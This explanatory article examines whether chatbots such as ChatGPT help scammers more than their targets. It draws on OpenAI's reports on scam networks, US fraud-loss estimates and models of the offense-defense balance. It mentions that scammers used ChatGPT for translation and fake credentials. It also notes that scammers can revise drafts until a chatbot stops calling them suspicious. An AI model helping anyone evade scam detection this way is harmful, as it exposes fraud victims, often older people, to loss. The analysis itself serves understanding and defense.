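OpenAI wrote that targeted ads appeared to be a key driver of engagement in the Date Bait case, and that AI-generated content was not "the decisive factor" across its cases. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. This is evidence that better writing doesn't help scammers much, but the posts came from propaganda campaigns, and view counts don't measure how much labor a scam center saves by using AI.

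It is uncertain how much money Date Bait took. OpenAI wrote that it was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month," and that the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. Together these figures suggest that each victim lost perhaps a few hundred dollars. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which is about $1,200 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently a conversion error). All the estimates rest on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify them, and workers who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

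The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026, which probably operated in or around the city of Poipet, raises the same problem. It may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its messages mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm this either, and does not know the total losses. A commenter on *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, asked how long the network had used ChatGPT before the ban, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Without knowing that, nobody can convert the number of targets into a rate and compare it with the number of scam checks.

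The Poipet case also involved harm beyond financial losses. Users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. Some of the people typing the scam messages may have been victims of trafficking.

One other operation, False Witness, has outside confirmation. The scammers, also from the February report, posed as law firms that could recover money for people who had already been defrauded. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to make fake bar association cards. The FBI issued a public alert about the scam, which confirms that it existed but not how much ChatGPT contributed.

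### Old scams at lower cost

Stubbs called scammers' use of AI "an evolution rather than a revolution" in the Fox News interview, and said in his talk for OpenAI that it made their old methods "cheaper and quicker." Lower costs can increase fraud even without any new kind of scam. If a worker can hold twice as many conversations in an hour, schemes that used to lose money may become profitable. Scams may also become profitable in languages for which hiring a translator was never worthwhile.

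In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI wrote that AI lets investment scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. It also warned that AI-generated videos and professional-looking endorsements make these scams harder to detect. Jorij Abraham, who runs the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, spoke of "the rise of AI enabled scams" even as he welcomed OpenAI as a member. In a poll that OpenAI published in its newsletter, three in five Americans said AI makes it easier for scammers to trick people.

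Stubbs accepts that efficiency is dangerous. He said in his talk that the everyday uses were in some ways "more worrying" than deepfakes, the faked videos and voices that people usually associate with AI scams. He is optimistic because he believes scam checks will prevent more harm than bans.

He may be right, but that argument compares two defenses rather than the good ChatGPT does with the harm. Suppose bans prevent 1,000 losses, scam checks prevent 10,000, and scammers' use of ChatGPT adds 20,000. Checks would then prevent ten times as many losses as bans, but ChatGPT would still have made fraud worse overall.

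### Why the loss figures do not settle it

Reported fraud losses are rising quickly. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from $12.5 billion the year before, according to AARP. The FBI's complaint center counted $20.9 billion in losses, up 26%.

Gallup found that only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and estimated total losses at $68 billion. The Consumer Federation of America put the cost of online scams and crimes at $148 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimated 2024 losses at up to $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

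| Estimate | Year | US losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | Consumer reports |
| FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints of internet crime |
| Gallup | 2025 | $68 billion | Survey of adults |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148 billion | FBI data, scaled up |
| FTC, adjusted | 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Allowance for unreported fraud |

The highest figure is about twelve times the lowest. A 10% or 20% change in fraud due to chatbots would be hard to detect within that range.

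The trend in losses does not isolate AI's effect either. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Losses then roughly doubled by 2025. Average growth was about 57% a year before ChatGPT and 27% a year after it. These figures show that losses can rise quickly without chatbots, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT reduced fraud, since scammers took time to adopt it and growth might have slowed further without it.

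Other causes are easier to identify. The Daily Hodl reported that the FTC attributed most of the increase since 2020 to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. AI may have helped scammers obtain some of these large payments, but the figures do not separate its effect from that of cryptocurrency, which lets scammers move money quickly across borders.

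In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The true figure for losses involving AI is probably far higher, because victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses but $8.6 billion of all losses, and the FBI took this gap as a sign that many victims do not realize AI may be involved. But the $893 million could also overstate how much chatbots add to fraud, because it includes scams that used cloned voices and fake videos, and some of the victims would have lost their money even if the scammer had not used AI.

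The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud does not settle the question. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all losses are both about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's count scaled up.

International figures don't show whether chatbots increase or reduce fraud overall either. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) estimated in 2025 that people in 42 countries had lost $442 billion to scams of all kinds. The news site PYMNTS reported the estimate under the headline *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), which gets the number wrong and could lead readers to attribute all the losses to AI.

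GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, reports that 9% had lost money to scams in the past year. The 2025 figure was 23%, but GASA changed its method between the two surveys, so the figures are not directly comparable. According to GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, the new survey asks people to confirm large losses and removes those above a household's annual income unless the respondent can account for them. In New Zealand, estimated total losses fell to about a sixth of the previous year's, although the share of adults who had encountered a scam rose from 82% to 83%, according to News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026).

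### Whether checking can catch up

Even if chatbots now help scammers more than their targets, the balance could change as more people learn to use them for protection. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the relative advantage between attackers and defenders changes as both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increases in investment favor the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

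A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose attackers have a probability *x* of finding a given flaw in a program, and defenders have the same probability of finding and fixing it. Attackers can exploit only the flaws they find and defenders miss, a share of *x*(1 − *x*). That share is 9% when *x* is 10%, rises to 25% when *x* is 50%, and falls back to 9% when *x* is 90%.

Scams differ from software flaws because a company can fix a flaw once for all its users, while a scam check protects one person from one message. Fraud may therefore not follow the same pattern, in which chatbots would increase it at first and then, much as Stubbs hopes, reduce it once checking became routine. Scammers can also check their own drafts with a chatbot and revise them until it stops calling them suspicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about software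 that finds security flaws, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity at organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that attackers gain an advantage if they invest and defenders do not. In the example above, if attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders still find only 10%, attackers can exploit 81% of all the flaws.

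Many people do not yet use chatbots to check for scams. In OpenAI's poll, 16% of older Americans did, compared with 36% of all adults. This gap matters because older people have the most to lose. In 2025, people aged 60 and over told the FBI they had lost $7.7 billion, which was 37% of all reported losses and 59% more than the year before. Their average loss was $38,500.

Income and education may create a similar gap. In the same poll, college graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to fear scams, but Gallup found that lower-income adults and those without a bachelor's degree were more likely to be victims. If worry leads people to check for scams with ChatGPT, the practice may spread fastest among people who are less likely to be victims.

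*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to help defenders is probably more useful than working out which side is ahead. For scams, that would mean getting more people, especially older adults, to check suspicious messages before paying. This would help whatever the true ratio of scam-spotting to scamming is, because teaching people to question a message gives scammers no new ability.
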